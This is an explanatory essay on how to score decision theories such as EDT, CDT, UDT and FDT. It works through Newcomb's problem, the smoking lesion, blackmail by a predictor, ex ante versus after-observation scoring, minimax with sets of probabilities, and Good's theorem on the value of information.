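# Choosing a utility measure for comparing decision algorithms

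## What a comparison of decision algorithms measures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain about the outcome of her choice. A decision algorithm takes a description of a situation and returns a choice, and a decision theory is a general rule for building or judging such algorithms. Supporters of competing decision theories often argue that agents who follow their theory end up with more utility, meaning more of whatever those agents value.

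Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that followers of their theory achieve more utility than followers of one or both of the standard theories in three well-known puzzles. By "utility achieved" they mean the amount they expect an agent to attain, on average, if she faces the puzzle repeatedly. This definition leaves open which facts stay the same each time she faces the puzzle. Two people can therefore agree on every payoff and probability in a puzzle and still name different winners, because one compares groups of people who chose differently while the other asks what a single person would have received by choosing differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors frequently declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

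### Expected utility, observations and policies

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without studying 5, and failing without studying −2. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study, even though not studying is better for her whether she passes or fails, because studying changes her chances of passing.

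An observation is anything the agent learns before she chooses. A policy is a function that assigns a choice to every observation she might make. If she will see either a clear or a cloudy sky and can take an umbrella or leave it, she has four possible policies, one of which is to take the umbrella only if the sky is cloudy. Her act is what she does this morning, while her policy also includes what she would have done if the sky had been different.

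Most of the trouble in this subject comes from predictors, which are beings or machines that forecast the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. Unlike in the student's case, the agent's act is then evidence about payoffs she can no longer influence.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to one-box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to two-box. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor forecast. She wants only money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to her.

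One-boxers receive on average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxers receive on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Some papers print $10,990 for the second figure, which leaves out the $1,000 that a two-boxer still collects from the transparent box when the opaque one is full. The $10 difference doesn't affect anyone's argument, but $11,000 is correct and agrees with the general formula that the statistician Neal (2026) gives in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. For a predictor of accuracy R, two-boxers average 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000 dollars and one-boxers average R × 1,000,000. One-boxers therefore average more whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

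Now take a thousand people, half of whom one-box, and sort them by what the opaque box contained.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 495 people, $1,000,000 each | 5 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 5 people, $1,001,000 each | 495 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The one-boxers lead by $979,000 in the last column, but the two-boxers lead by exactly $1,000 in each of the other two. Both results are true of the same thousand people, and no further fact about them would show which comparison should count. The one-boxers lead overall because nearly all of them faced full boxes, and nobody's choice changed how much money was in a box.

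People have disagreed about Newcomb's problem from the start. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, presented Nozick's review of readers' letters. Of the first 148 attempts at a solution, 89 were for one box and 37 were for two. In the rest, readers cheated or rejected the set-up. Neal writes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

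### Evidential, causal and policy-level theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the best expected results. Write P(S | A) for the probability of a state of the world S given that she does A, and U for the utility of the outcome. The expected utility of A is then a sum over all the possible states:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

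In Newcomb's problem, the two states are a full and an empty opaque box. The box is 99% likely to be full if the agent one-boxes and 1% likely if the agent two-boxes. The formula therefore gives the group averages, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act that she expects to cause the best results. It has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. In the philosopher David Lewis's version the sum runs over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account K of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now:

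EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The two formulas differ in their weights. P(K) is the same for every act, because the act cannot affect which hypothesis K is true. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the opaque box being full. One-boxing then scores p × 1,000,000. Two-boxing scores p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which is p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of p, so CDT recommends it however accurate the predictor is. The two formulas agree for the student with the exam, because studying is correlated with passing only to the extent that it helps cause it.

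A newer family of theories recommends the act that belongs to the best policy or the best algorithm output. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT). It asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and to work out which string to output. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states the procedure formally. Before looking at any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best one, f\*. When X arrives, it returns f\*(X) without using X to re-rank the mappings.

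Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor has in effect already computed the same function, just as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. So when the agent supposes that her function returns "one box", she also supposes that the predictor predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula ranks single acts, though they prefer a version that ranks policies. UDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing.

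### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. The agent knows this before she chooses, and she wants only money. One-boxers conclude that it is irrational for her to two-box and that any theory that recommends it is defective. Two-boxers accept the figures and fully expect to leave with $1,000, but they deny that the conclusion follows.

Lewis, a two-boxer, gave the classic reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. Their options were $1,000 and nothing. The one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Two-boxers missed out on the million, he said, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis preferred to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the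 choice had caused the reward. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the comparison with air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket will not make anyone rich.

A second puzzle, the smoking lesion, strengthens this reply. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Abstainers then average $990,000 and smokers $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Yet it would be odd to give up smoking for that reason, since quitting would not remove the lesion.

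Yudkowsky and Soares list this puzzle as one where CDT, which recommends smoking, outperforms EDT, which in its usual form recommends abstaining. They must be comparing agents who have the same risk of the lesion but follow different theories, because the smoker then comes out $1,000 ahead. If they were comparing people who smoke with people who abstain, the abstainers would be far richer. They justify treating the two puzzles differently by arguing that a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not. That may well be right, but it is an argument about which comparison to make, which the phrase "utility achieved" does not specify.

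Lewis did not think his reply should convert anybody. He asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could enrich people who are irrational by the one-boxers' own standard, and he concluded that they need not. A predictor might announce that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. Whichever choice that is, the announcement makes it strong evidence of a million, so EDT no longer condemns it. A predictor can therefore richly reward evidential irrationality in advance only if the people choosing don't know she is doing so. Lewis called the dispute a standoff because one-boxers can consistently treat riches as a test of rationality and two-boxers can consistently deny that they are one.

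### The choices an evaluator must make

To rank decision algorithms, we first have to decide whether to vary the act, the policy or the whole theory. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) traces the Newcomb dispute to this choice. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it cannot influence, two-boxing wins by $1,000. If we vary the theory the agent follows and let the predictor respond to it, the theories that recommend one-boxing win.

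Even then, the result depends on the predictor. Sjölander scores a theory by the average utility a population would get if a policy-maker imposed the theory on everyone. Suppose the predictor uses only traits that the theory doesn't change, such as age and education, and predicts two-boxing for half the population. Then a population of one-boxing EDT followers averages $500,000 and a population of CDT followers averages $501,000. If the predictor instead tracks the imposed theory with 99% accuracy, the averages return to $990,000 and $11,000. The two theories tie when switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

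The score also depends on when expected utility is calculated. The ex ante score of a policy is its expected utility before the agent makes her observation. The at-observation score of a choice or policy is its expected utility given what she has observed. In Newcomb's problem as described here, she sees nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so the distinction makes no difference, but it matters a great deal when she can see into both boxes before choosing.

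An average also needs a population of cases, the set of possible situations it covers. In the table of a thousand people, the average could cover everyone who made the same choice, or only those who made the same choice and faced the same box contents. William Bamberger, an economist whose letter Nozick quoted in Gardner's column, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups when they should compare the payoffs available to one individual.

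We have to define those cases by what somebody knows, and the agent may know more or less than the analyst, the person who sets up the problem and scores the algorithms. Neal uses separate symbols for an outside observer's probabilities and the participant's. He discusses a philosophy graduate student who knows that the predictor asked her only about her field of study and that philosophy graduate students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can infer that her opaque box is empty. The observer's record of 99% accuracy is still correct, but she can no longer use it to work out what one-boxing would be worth.

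When an agent may make the same observation more than once, a comparison can depend on whether the evaluator counts histories or observations. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent makes an observation once or twice, with her memory wiped in between. Counting histories gives the two-observation history a weight of one half, while counting observations gives it two thirds. A bet on the coin can therefore look good under one method and bad under the other.

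Finally, the evaluator has to combine results from different problems. On the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares use, EDT beats CDT by $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses to it by $1,000 in the smoking lesion. EDT is $978,000 ahead if the evaluator adds up the money, but the two theories are tied if the evaluator counts wins.

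## Whether to score acts, policies or whole theories

Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. The pharmacist changes the treatment, the independent variable, and records what happens to the disease while keeping everything else the same. A decision theorist runs thought experiments and deduces the results from the description of the problem, but she also has to choose what to change. Greene adds that people who choose differently can disagree about Newcomb's problem even if they agree about what expected utility is.

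### Three experiments on Newcomb's problem

Greene uses a version by the philosopher James Joyce that has no boxes. On Monday a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday he predicted your answer, and he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse.

If the experimenter varies only the act, Friday's deposit stays the same, so accepting makes you $1,000 richer. This would still be true if the psychologist told you your balance before you answered. Scoring acts therefore favors two-boxing in both the ordinary puzzle and the transparent version, where the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing.

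An evidential decision theorist can run a different experiment on acts, sorting people by what they did and holding fixed only the facts that the act gives no evidence about. The act does give evidence about the prediction, so the prediction varies with it, and one-boxers win by $979,000. Greene calls this experiment nonstandard because it measures a correlation rather than an effect, but doubts that this will bother people who already deny that rational choice depends on causes. If the psychologist reveals the balance first, the act gives no further evidence about it, and two-boxers win by $1,000 again. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing in the ordinary puzzle and two-boxing in the transparent one.

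In the third experiment, the independent variable is the theory. Before the psychologist makes any predictions, the experimenter gives one group a theory that recommends refusing the money and another group a theory that recommends accepting it. The psychologist then predicts both groups with his usual accuracy. The group given the refusing theory again comes out $979,000 ahead, but this time the difference in theories caused the gap, because the theories influenced the predictions. That group also stays ahead if the psychologist reveals the balance, because people whose theory recommends refusing even when they can see the million will usually see it.

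This experiment has to start early enough for the theory to make a difference, so Greene starts it when the agent could first adopt one. If the psychologist made his prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can have influenced it. Greene thinks an experimenter who went back further and varied whatever produced the agent would be testing an "agent generator" rather than the agent's own rationality.

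### Why varying the theory does not reward every correlation

Sorting people by their acts gives the same averages as assigning them theories in Newcomb's problem, but not in the smoking lesion. If we sort people by whether they smoke, abstainers average far more than smokers. Suppose instead that we assign theories, and that half of the population develops the lesion whatever theory they follow. The chance of escaping cancer is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99, or one half. A population whose theory recommends abstaining averages $500,000, and one whose theory recommends smoking averages $501,000.

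Smoking wins by $1,000, as it does when we vary the act. The correlation between smoking and cancer disappears because people with the lesion now follow the assigned theory like everyone else. According to Greene, neither the agent's decision nor her theory affects whether the lesion forms, so a theory that recommends abstaining prevents only the pleasure of smoking. If her theory did affect the lesion, the case would be a Newcomb problem. Sjölander's predictor who looked only at age and education produced the same two averages for the same reason.

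Another of Greene's cases shows how much the scores for acts and theories can differ. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a traveler will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for her in the predicted city. The philosopher Arif Ahmed added a coin that she can buy for $1 and flip to pick a city. Death cannot predict how it will land. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 and that Death is right about 99% of the people who choose without the coin. Travelers whose theory recommends buying the coin average $499,999, while those whose theory recommends choosing a city themselves average $10,000.

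If we vary only the act, the coin looks like a waste of a dollar. Let q be the probability the traveler gives to Death being in Aleppo. She survives with probability q if she goes to Damascus and 1 − q if she goes to Aleppo. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so one of the cities is always worth at least $500,000, while the coin is worth $499,999. Greene suggests a way for causal decision theorists to recommend the coin anyway. If the two cities are tied, the traveler has to break the tie, and her real options are a method Death can predict and a method he can't. An act's score can therefore depend on how the evaluator describes the options.

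### What "gets the most utility" could mean

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) applies a more general distinction from moral philosophy to these disputes. An evaluative focal point is the kind of thing a theory evaluates, such as an act, a character, a disposition or a set of rules. A theory can evaluate some of these directly and others indirectly. Rule-consequentialism, for example, evaluates sets of rules by their consequences but evaluates an act by whether it conforms to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences.

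MacAskill also separates a criterion of rightness (the standard that makes a choice right) from a decision procedure (the method someone uses to choose). In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She would do better following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early.

MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares mean several different things when they claim that FDT gets the most utility. Sometimes they compare agents who follow FDT with agents who follow other theories. Sometimes they ask how much utility an agent would get on average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, or claim more utility "in expectation" without saying when the expectation is taken. Elsewhere they appeal to what theories tend to achieve in practice, to results in fair problems only, or to what the agent would get in other possible worlds.

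On MacAskill's reading, FDT's proponents most often mean that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over her lifetime. This is a claim about decision procedures, but philosophers usually put forward CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts, so MacAskill finds it odd to compare all three as rivals. The best procedure for a human is probably none of them, because nobody could do the calculations from moment to moment, and rules of thumb would work better.

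Greene's framework can accommodate this last point. An act has the same results however the agent arrived at it, but a theory does worse if she runs out of time to apply it. Anyone who scores whole theories therefore has to say whether the score counts the time and effort of applying them. It doesn't in idealized decision theory, but non-idealized decision theory does take the agent's limits into account.

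Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that parents had to hide from their children. MacAskill replies that a parent's hopes depend on what the world is like. If the daughter might carry a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, the parent should hope she follows EDT. If the parent knows she doesn't carry it, CDT is better, because she can then enjoy smoking. If she will face boxes filled by a long-dead predictor, a parent who knows their contents should also hope for CDT, since it will get her the extra $1,000.

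The gene example depends on the difference between hoping that a daughter follows a theory and choosing the theory for her. Learning that she follows EDT is good news because it suggests that she doesn't carry the gene. But choosing her theory would not change her genes, so a parent who could choose should pick one that lets her smoke. MacAskill's example therefore counts against an argument about what parents would be glad to hear, but not against Greene's experiment, in which the experimenter assigns the theory.

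Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the claim is perfectly definite for UDT. It means that UDT's policy has the highest expected utility according to the prior, the agent's probability distribution before it observes anything. Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some predictable way of putting agents into it, and that we should score agents on how they handle that whole process.

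Demski's standard scores policies, which are broader than acts but narrower than theories. A policy includes what the agent would do after observations she never makes, and a predictor can respond to that. But two theories that lead to the same policy get the same score, no matter how their followers reason or how long they take. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, EDT, UDT and FDT all score $990,000. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs either a problem in which their policies differ or a measure that also counts the harms and benefits of following a theory.

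### Eight readings of "theory X is better than theory Y"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay by TruePath, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, divides the question more finely. It starts from the premise that a physical agent will do whatever her makeup and the laws of physics dictate. To ask how well she would have done if she had chosen differently, we have to imagine that something else had been different too, and specify what.

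TruePath illustrates the danger with someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. A theory that told her to float gently to the ground would get an excellent score if we counted floating as one of her options. Newcomb's problem has a milder version of this difficulty, because it is set up so that we treat taking one box or two as a free choice while assuming that the agent's choice was predictable.

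TruePath lists eight things that "X is better than Y" might mean and works out two of them. If a miracle overrides the agent's makeup at the moment of choice, the prediction no longer has to match what she does, so two-boxing wins and CDT does better. If we compare how actual agents fare when they make each choice, EDT does better more or less by definition. For the other six, TruePath says only that the answer depends on the problems the agent will face. The table works them out for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, assuming that the predictor responds to the agent's makeup and the lesion doesn't.

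| X is better than Y if... | Choices that do best | Theory favored |
|---|---|---|
| 1. a miracle at the moment of choice would turn out better by following X's advice | Two-box, smoke | CDT |
| 2. actual agents who more often choose as X advises do better | One-box, abstain | EDT |
| 3. actual agents who adopt X do better | One-box; smoke or abstain | FDT or EDT |
| 4. a miracle that set the agent's makeup would turn out better if she then tended to choose as X advises | One-box, smoke | FDT |
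| 5. the same miracle would turn out better if she then applied X | One-box, smoke | FDT |
| 6. agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt X, once they consider it, do better | One-box; smoke or abstain | FDT or EDT |
| 7. programmers who write agents that favor X's choices produce agents that do better | One-box, smoke | FDT |
| 8. programmers who themselves accept X produce agents that do better | One-box, smoke | Usually a tie |

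Readings 2, 3 and 6 compare people as they are, so any correlation in the population can affect the result. Suppose that people with the lesion like to smoke and are therefore drawn to theories that permit it. Followers of EDT will then have less cancer than followers of FDT, even though following EDT doesn't prevent cancer. If the lesion is unrelated to the theories people adopt, FDT's followers do better, because they one-box and also enjoy smoking.

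Readings 4, 5 and 7 all involve changing the agent's makeup from outside, as Greene's experiment on theories does, and they favor the same choices. They can still differ when applying a theory has consequences of its own. TruePath imagines demons who punish agents for applying a particular theory. If that theory were CDT, the demon would punish an agent who applied it but not one who made the same choices by habit. Evaluators usually exclude these demons as unfair.

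Under reading 8, a programmer who accepts CDT and writes her agent before the prediction will write a one-boxer, because her code will cause the prediction. Her agent averages $990,000, the same as the agent of a programmer who accepts EDT or FDT. CDT therefore ties with them when we ask which theory the programmer should believe, though it does much worse when we ask which theory an agent should follow in Newcomb's problem. CDT no longer ties if she writes the code after the prediction, because she will then write a two-boxer. TruePath concludes from the whole list that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best.

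### Whether a good disposition makes an act rational

Causal decision theorists can accept every figure from Greene's experiment on theories and still recommend two-boxing. They can say that decision theory judges acts, and that which disposition is best to have is a separate question. MacAskill proposes a view of this kind, which applies CDT separately to every focal point. On his view, the right act, character, rule or disposition is the one that maximizes expected utility. A rational disposition can then produce an irrational act without contradiction, because the two verdicts are about different things.

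Blackmail is a good test of this view. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory*, describes a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Threatening you costs him a little, so he does it only if he expects you to pay. Suppose publication would cost you $1,000 and his predictions are right 99% of the time. Once he has threatened you, paying saves you $900. But people disposed to pay receive the threat 99% of the time and lose an average of $99, while people disposed to refuse receive it 1% of the time and lose an average of $10. On MacAskill's view, you should be the kind of person who refuses, but if the threat comes anyway, the rational act is to pay.

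Schmied suggests that the two camps could stop arguing if they used separate names. "Decision theory" would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study what we should have committed ourselves to, even when keeping the commitment is irrational. Schmied offers this framing as a way to make FDT's advice easier to accept. Schmied thinks the framing fails in the end, but still prefers it to MacAskill's, which gives separate verdicts on personalities, rules and dispositions instead of the single idea that you should act as you would have committed yourself to act.

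Other defenders of policy-level theories don't want to give up the word "rational". A commenter on Schmied's essay argues that, until someone has ruled out a more elegant account of rationality, we shouldn't concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) treats the dispute as the old debate about whether to pay a blackmailer, and argues that predictors who forecast what someone would do in hypothetical situations turn a decision problem into something like a game. This explains why a sensible policy can look irrational in the rare case where the threat comes anyway.

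Greene's own reply is that weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can keep someone from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. Among people with the same abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best are plausibly the most rational. Philosophers such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had defended similar ideas. Two-boxers cannot object that the predictor rewards irrationality, because she rewards anyone she predicts will one-box, whatever their reasons.

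The handicap can also appear without a predictor. In a puzzle called Satan's Apple, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Eating one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so each piece is worth eating whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every piece, she eats them all and is expelled. Greene thinks that people who care only about the effects of single acts should accept this result.

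Greene also cites the economist Thomas Schelling to support judging rules by their results. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Players who choose at random, as standard game theory advises, win half the time. Real people do better because most of them say heads. If 80% do, two strangers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Schelling concluded that the best available rule is a rational rule, whatever its justification. However, the example doesn't favor theories over acts, because saying heads is also the best act when most people say heads.

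Greene's case therefore depends on a further principle, that the rational act is the one recommended by the theory that does best. A person deciding what to teach her children, or what kind of person to become, doesn't need this principle, because she is choosing a procedure or a disposition. Someone already holding the blackmailer's letter can choose only whether to pay. The $99 and $10 averages give her a reason to refuse only if she accepts Greene's principle, and we can't use them to show that she should accept it, because people who reject the principle agree on the averages.

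## When scoring before and after an observation gives the same answer

The blackmail victim gets opposite advice before and after the letter arrives, but in most decisions the advice is the same. A doctor who orders a test will treat the same patients whether she decides in advance how to respond to each result or waits for the result and then decides. An evaluator looking for the doctor's best policy can therefore use either the ex ante score or the at-observation score.

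### A medical test

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease. A free test detects 90% of cases and gives a negative result for 80% of healthy patients. Treatment costs 20 and always cures the disease, while untreated disease costs 100. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The test is also positive for 180 of the 900 healthy patients. A patient who tests positive therefore has a one-in-three chance of having the disease. Of the 730 patients who test negative, only 10 have it.

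After a positive result, treating a patient costs 20 and not treating her costs 33.3 on average. After a negative result, treating her still costs 20, but not treating her costs 1.37 on average. The at-observation scores therefore favor treating only after a positive result.

We get the ex ante scores by comparing the doctor's four possible policies before anyone takes the test. The middle columns show how much each result adds to the expected loss per patient.

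| Policy | From positive results | From negative results | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only after a positive result | 5.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Never treat | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Always treat | 5.4 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| Treat only after a negative result | 9.0 | 14.6 | 23.6 |

Scoring before or after the test result selects the same policy. The loss from positive results depends only on what the doctor does after a positive result, and likewise for negative results, so she can minimize the total loss by minimizing the loss from each result separately.

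The two scores agree only on which policy is best. If one doctor never treats and another always treats, the first does better after a negative result and worse after a positive one, so the at-observation scores don't produce an overall winner. Ranking the doctors requires weighting the score after each result by how often that result occurs, and the weighted total is the ex ante score.

### The general proof

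Write π for a policy, o for an observation and u for utility. If the agent makes exactly one observation from a list, the ex ante score of π is

V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × E[u | o, π]

Here P(o | π) is the probability that she observes o if she follows π, and E[u | o, π] is her expected utility when she follows π and observes o. The formula only groups the cases by observation before averaging them.

Now make two assumptions. The policy doesn't change the chance of any observation, so we can write P(o) instead of P(o | π). And the expected payoff after o depends only on the act π(o) that the policy assigns to o. Write f(o, a) for the at-observation score of act a. The ex ante score becomes

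V(π) = Σ P(o) × f(o, π(o))

Suppose a policy π\* assigns a best act to every observation of positive probability. Each term in the sum that gives its ex ante score is then at least as large as the matching term for any other policy, so no policy scores higher.

Conversely, suppose a policy assigns an inferior act to some observation o of positive probability. Replacing only that act with a better one changes one term of the sum and raises V by P(o) times the improvement, so the original policy was not the best. Observations of zero probability add nothing to the sum, so a policy can assign any act to them without affecting its ex ante score.

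### Normal form and extensive form

Statisticians have used both methods for decades. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), a textbook first published in the 1960s, treats them as the two basic modes of analysis. In normal-form analysis, the statistician lists every policy, or "decision rule", calculates its expected result and chooses the best. In extensive-form analysis, she draws a tree of what might happen, finds the best act after each possible observation and works backwards. Extensive-form analysis is usually less work. With ten possible test results and three treatments, there are 59,049 policies to evaluate but only 30 pairs of a result and a treatment.

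The ex ante score of a decision rule, measured as a loss, is its Bayes risk, which is the rule's expected loss in each state of the world, averaged over the prior. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, a patient with the disease loses 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 on average, and a healthy patient loses 0.2 × 20 = 4. The Bayes risk is 0.1 × 28 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.4.

The at-observation score is called the posterior expected loss. It is 20 after a positive result and 1.37 after a negative one, and the probability-weighted average of the two is again 6.4, because both calculations add up the same losses in a different order. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) sets out the general result using Fubini's theorem, which lets us change the order of integration. A rule minimizes Bayes risk if and only if it minimizes posterior expected loss after every observation, except perhaps a set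 of observations with zero probability.

Statisticians have still argued about which calculation is right. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, evaluated rules before seeing the data. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician James Berger accepted that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent but called the at-observation view "correct" and Wald's view "bizarre". The choice of approach would not change any patient's treatment at the clinic, but it can change what an agent should do when one of the proof's assumptions is false.

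### What can separate the two scores

The chance of an observation may depend on the policy. Patients who hear that a clinic treats everyone who tests positive may avoid the test, and in the transparent Newcomb's problem the agent's policy affects whether she sees a full box. In such cases, changing one act also changes the weights in the sum, so an act that looks worse after o can still raise V.

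The payoff after one observation may also depend on what the agent would have done after another. If a manufacturer charges more for the treatment when a clinic's protocol is to treat everyone, the cost of treating a patient who tests positive depends on what the doctor would do after a negative result. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, the agent's reward when a coin lands one way depends on whether she would have paid if it had landed the other way.

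An agent may make the same observation twice in one history, like the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell which of two exits he has reached. Sorting histories by observation then counts any such history twice.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent's beliefs form a single probability distribution. An agent with little evidence may instead use a set of distributions, all of which she considers possible. She can then choose by the minimax rule, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

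### Why sets of probabilities cause disagreement

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe an agent who has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if she is wrong. She knows that Y has a 2/3 chance of being 1. Before predicting, she observes X, which is also 0 or 1, but she has no idea how X and Y are related. Her set of probabilities therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y in which Y has a 2/3 chance of being 1.

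Before the observation, her best policy is to predict 1 whatever she sees, which has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. If she then sees X = 0, Y could certainly be 0, because X always equals Y, or certainly be 1, because X is always the opposite of Y. Either prediction therefore has a worst-case loss of 1. She does better by choosing her prediction with a fair coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. The same is true if she sees X = 1. She therefore knows in advance that she will abandon her policy whatever she observes, and that doing so will raise her expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2. As Grünwald and Halpern argued earlier in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, an agent who uses minimax can sometimes do better by ignoring information than by updating on it.

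The two scores disagree because the worst cases after the two observations cannot both be true. If Y were certain to be 0 whether X was 0 or 1, Y would never be 1, but she knows it usually is.

Grünwald and Halpern describe the disagreement as a difference between two games against a bookie who gains whatever the agent loses. If the bookie has to choose a distribution before anyone sees X, the agent should predict 1, both before and after the observation. If he can choose after seeing X, she should toss the coin, again both before and after. In the second game, the observation can hurt her because he learns from it too. On this account, she isn't inconsistent as long as she knows which game she is playing.

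The scores agree if the set of distributions is "rectangular", meaning that the set also contains every combination of the chances of X from one distribution with the chances of Y after each value of X from any others. One distribution can then contain the worst case for every observation. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, in a rectangular set, any policy that is minimax-optimal after every observation is also minimax-optimal beforehand. The converse holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive chance. But to make the set in their example rectangular, the agent would have to include every possible distribution over X and Y. This would discard the only thing she knew about Y, and she would toss a coin both before and after the observation.

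Lim gives an example in which even the score of a fixed act changes. An official believes that a new program might help or harm people. She is unsure how large the benefits and harms would be, but she believes that they average out to exactly zero. Before she sees any study, approving the program has a worst-case expected loss of 0. Suppose that a study will correctly indicate the direction of the effect 90% of the time, and that she will approve the program whatever it finds. The worst-case expected losses after the two possible findings average 0.8. The worst case is large harms after a bad finding and small benefits after a good one, a combination she had ruled out by assuming that benefits and harms cancel out.

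Lim treats the ex ante score as the benchmark because it preserves the beliefs the agent started with. The at-observation score is often easier to calculate, and it avoids plans the agent will later want to abandon. Lim would still restrict it to sets of distributions where taking a separate worst case after each observation doesn't bring in excluded beliefs.

### Good's theorem on free information

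Without the test, a doctor at the clinic would do best by never treating anyone, at an expected loss of 10. With the test, she can reduce the loss to 6.4, so the test is worth 3.6 per patient and she should pay up to that amount for it. If treatment cost 50 instead of 20, she wouldn't treat patients even after a positive result, and the test would be worth nothing. Its value can't be negative, because she can always ignore the result.

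The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched it in an unpublished note. In the notation above, an agent who chooses immediately gets the value on the left, and an agent who looks first gets the value on the right:

max over a of Σ P(o) × f(o, a) ≤ Σ P(o) × max over a of f(o, a)

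On the left, she has to choose one act for all observations, while on the right she can choose a different act for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can set the best tax regime for each state will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose the same regime everywhere.

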